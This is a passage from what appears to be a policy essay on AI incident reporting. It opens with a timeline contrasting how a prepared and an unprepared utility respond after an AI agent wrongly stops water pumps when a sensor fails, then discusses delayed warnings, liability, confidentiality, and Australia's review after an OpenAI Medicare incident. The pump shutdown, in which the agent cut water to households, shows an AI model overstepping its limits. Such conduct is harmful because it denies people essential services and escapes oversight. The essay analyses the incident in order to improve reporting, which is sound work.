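| 8 hours | Developer warns the 11 other utilities | The other utilities continue as before |
| 20 hours | Early warning to the cybersecurity authority names the model version | Early warning mentions only the sensor |
| 30 hours | Reviewer arrives and reads the logs | Staff replace the sensor and close the case |
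| 54 hours | Reviewer makes the saved model fail in 7 of 10 runs and writes an artificial test without secret data | No investigation |
| Day 5 | Courier delivers a block on unapproved pump commands | No correction |
| Day 7 | Logs remain in sealed storage | Site deletes the logs |
| Day 19 | Agent works with the block in place | Another sensor fails, the agent stops the pumps again, and an engineer suspects it |
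| Day 24 | Developer trains a corrected model | Utility gets past the supplier's support line to the developer, which warns the others |
| Day 40 | Utility installs the corrected model | Developer is still waiting for a reviewer's clearance |

The other utilities get their warning after eight hours in the first version and 24 days in the second. Suppose a sensor fails this way once a year on average at each of them.

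- Expected failures in 8 hours: 11 × 8 / 8,760 ≈ 0.01
- Expected failures in 24 days: 11 × 24 / 365 ≈ 0.72

With independent failures, 0.72 means roughly an even chance that at least one more town loses its water before the warning arrives.

A notice clause alone would have saved little of this time. The unprepared utility lost its first 19 days because nobody compared the agent's commands with the pump log, so nobody recognised that there was a failure to report. After day 19, the clause would have saved most of the five days spent on the support line. The lack of a cleared reviewer delayed the correction, which could take months if the fault were in the model itself.

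### Fear of exposure and liability

Companies and public bodies have good reason to worry that a report will become public. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email to Services Australia. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident after a senator asked for them. A utility that reported a weakness in its controls would not want the press to publish it before the utility had fixed it.

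This is a reason to keep the report short and send it to a confidential recipient, but not to withhold it. Forty thousand households already know the water stopped. The sensitive fact is that an agent running version 7 could control the pumps, and the authority could keep that confidential until the affected sites have installed the correction. The law would have to protect the report from disclosure until then, because a parliamentary request may override an official's promise of confidentiality.

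Fear of liability is harder to remove, because a report is dated proof that a company knew about a problem. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare incident because nobody had formally reported a crime. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a company is safer saying less.

Australia may change this. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the acceptance creates no duty yet and sets no start date. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties. Such protection makes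 sense if it rewards prompt reporting without excusing the harm, and if companies lose it when they wait weeks after documenting an incident.

Confidentiality terms and dependence on a company's goodwill can also limit what an outside investigator publishes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it marks. But it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An authority with a legal right to the evidence would depend less on a company's goodwill, though it would still need staff with the skill and clearance to use that evidence.

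The public can also miss the lessons of an incident when a government investigates it. According to Bot Mutiny, Australia published the recommendations of its Medicare review but not the findings, so a health agency in another country can't read what the review concluded about why nobody noticed the agent in June.
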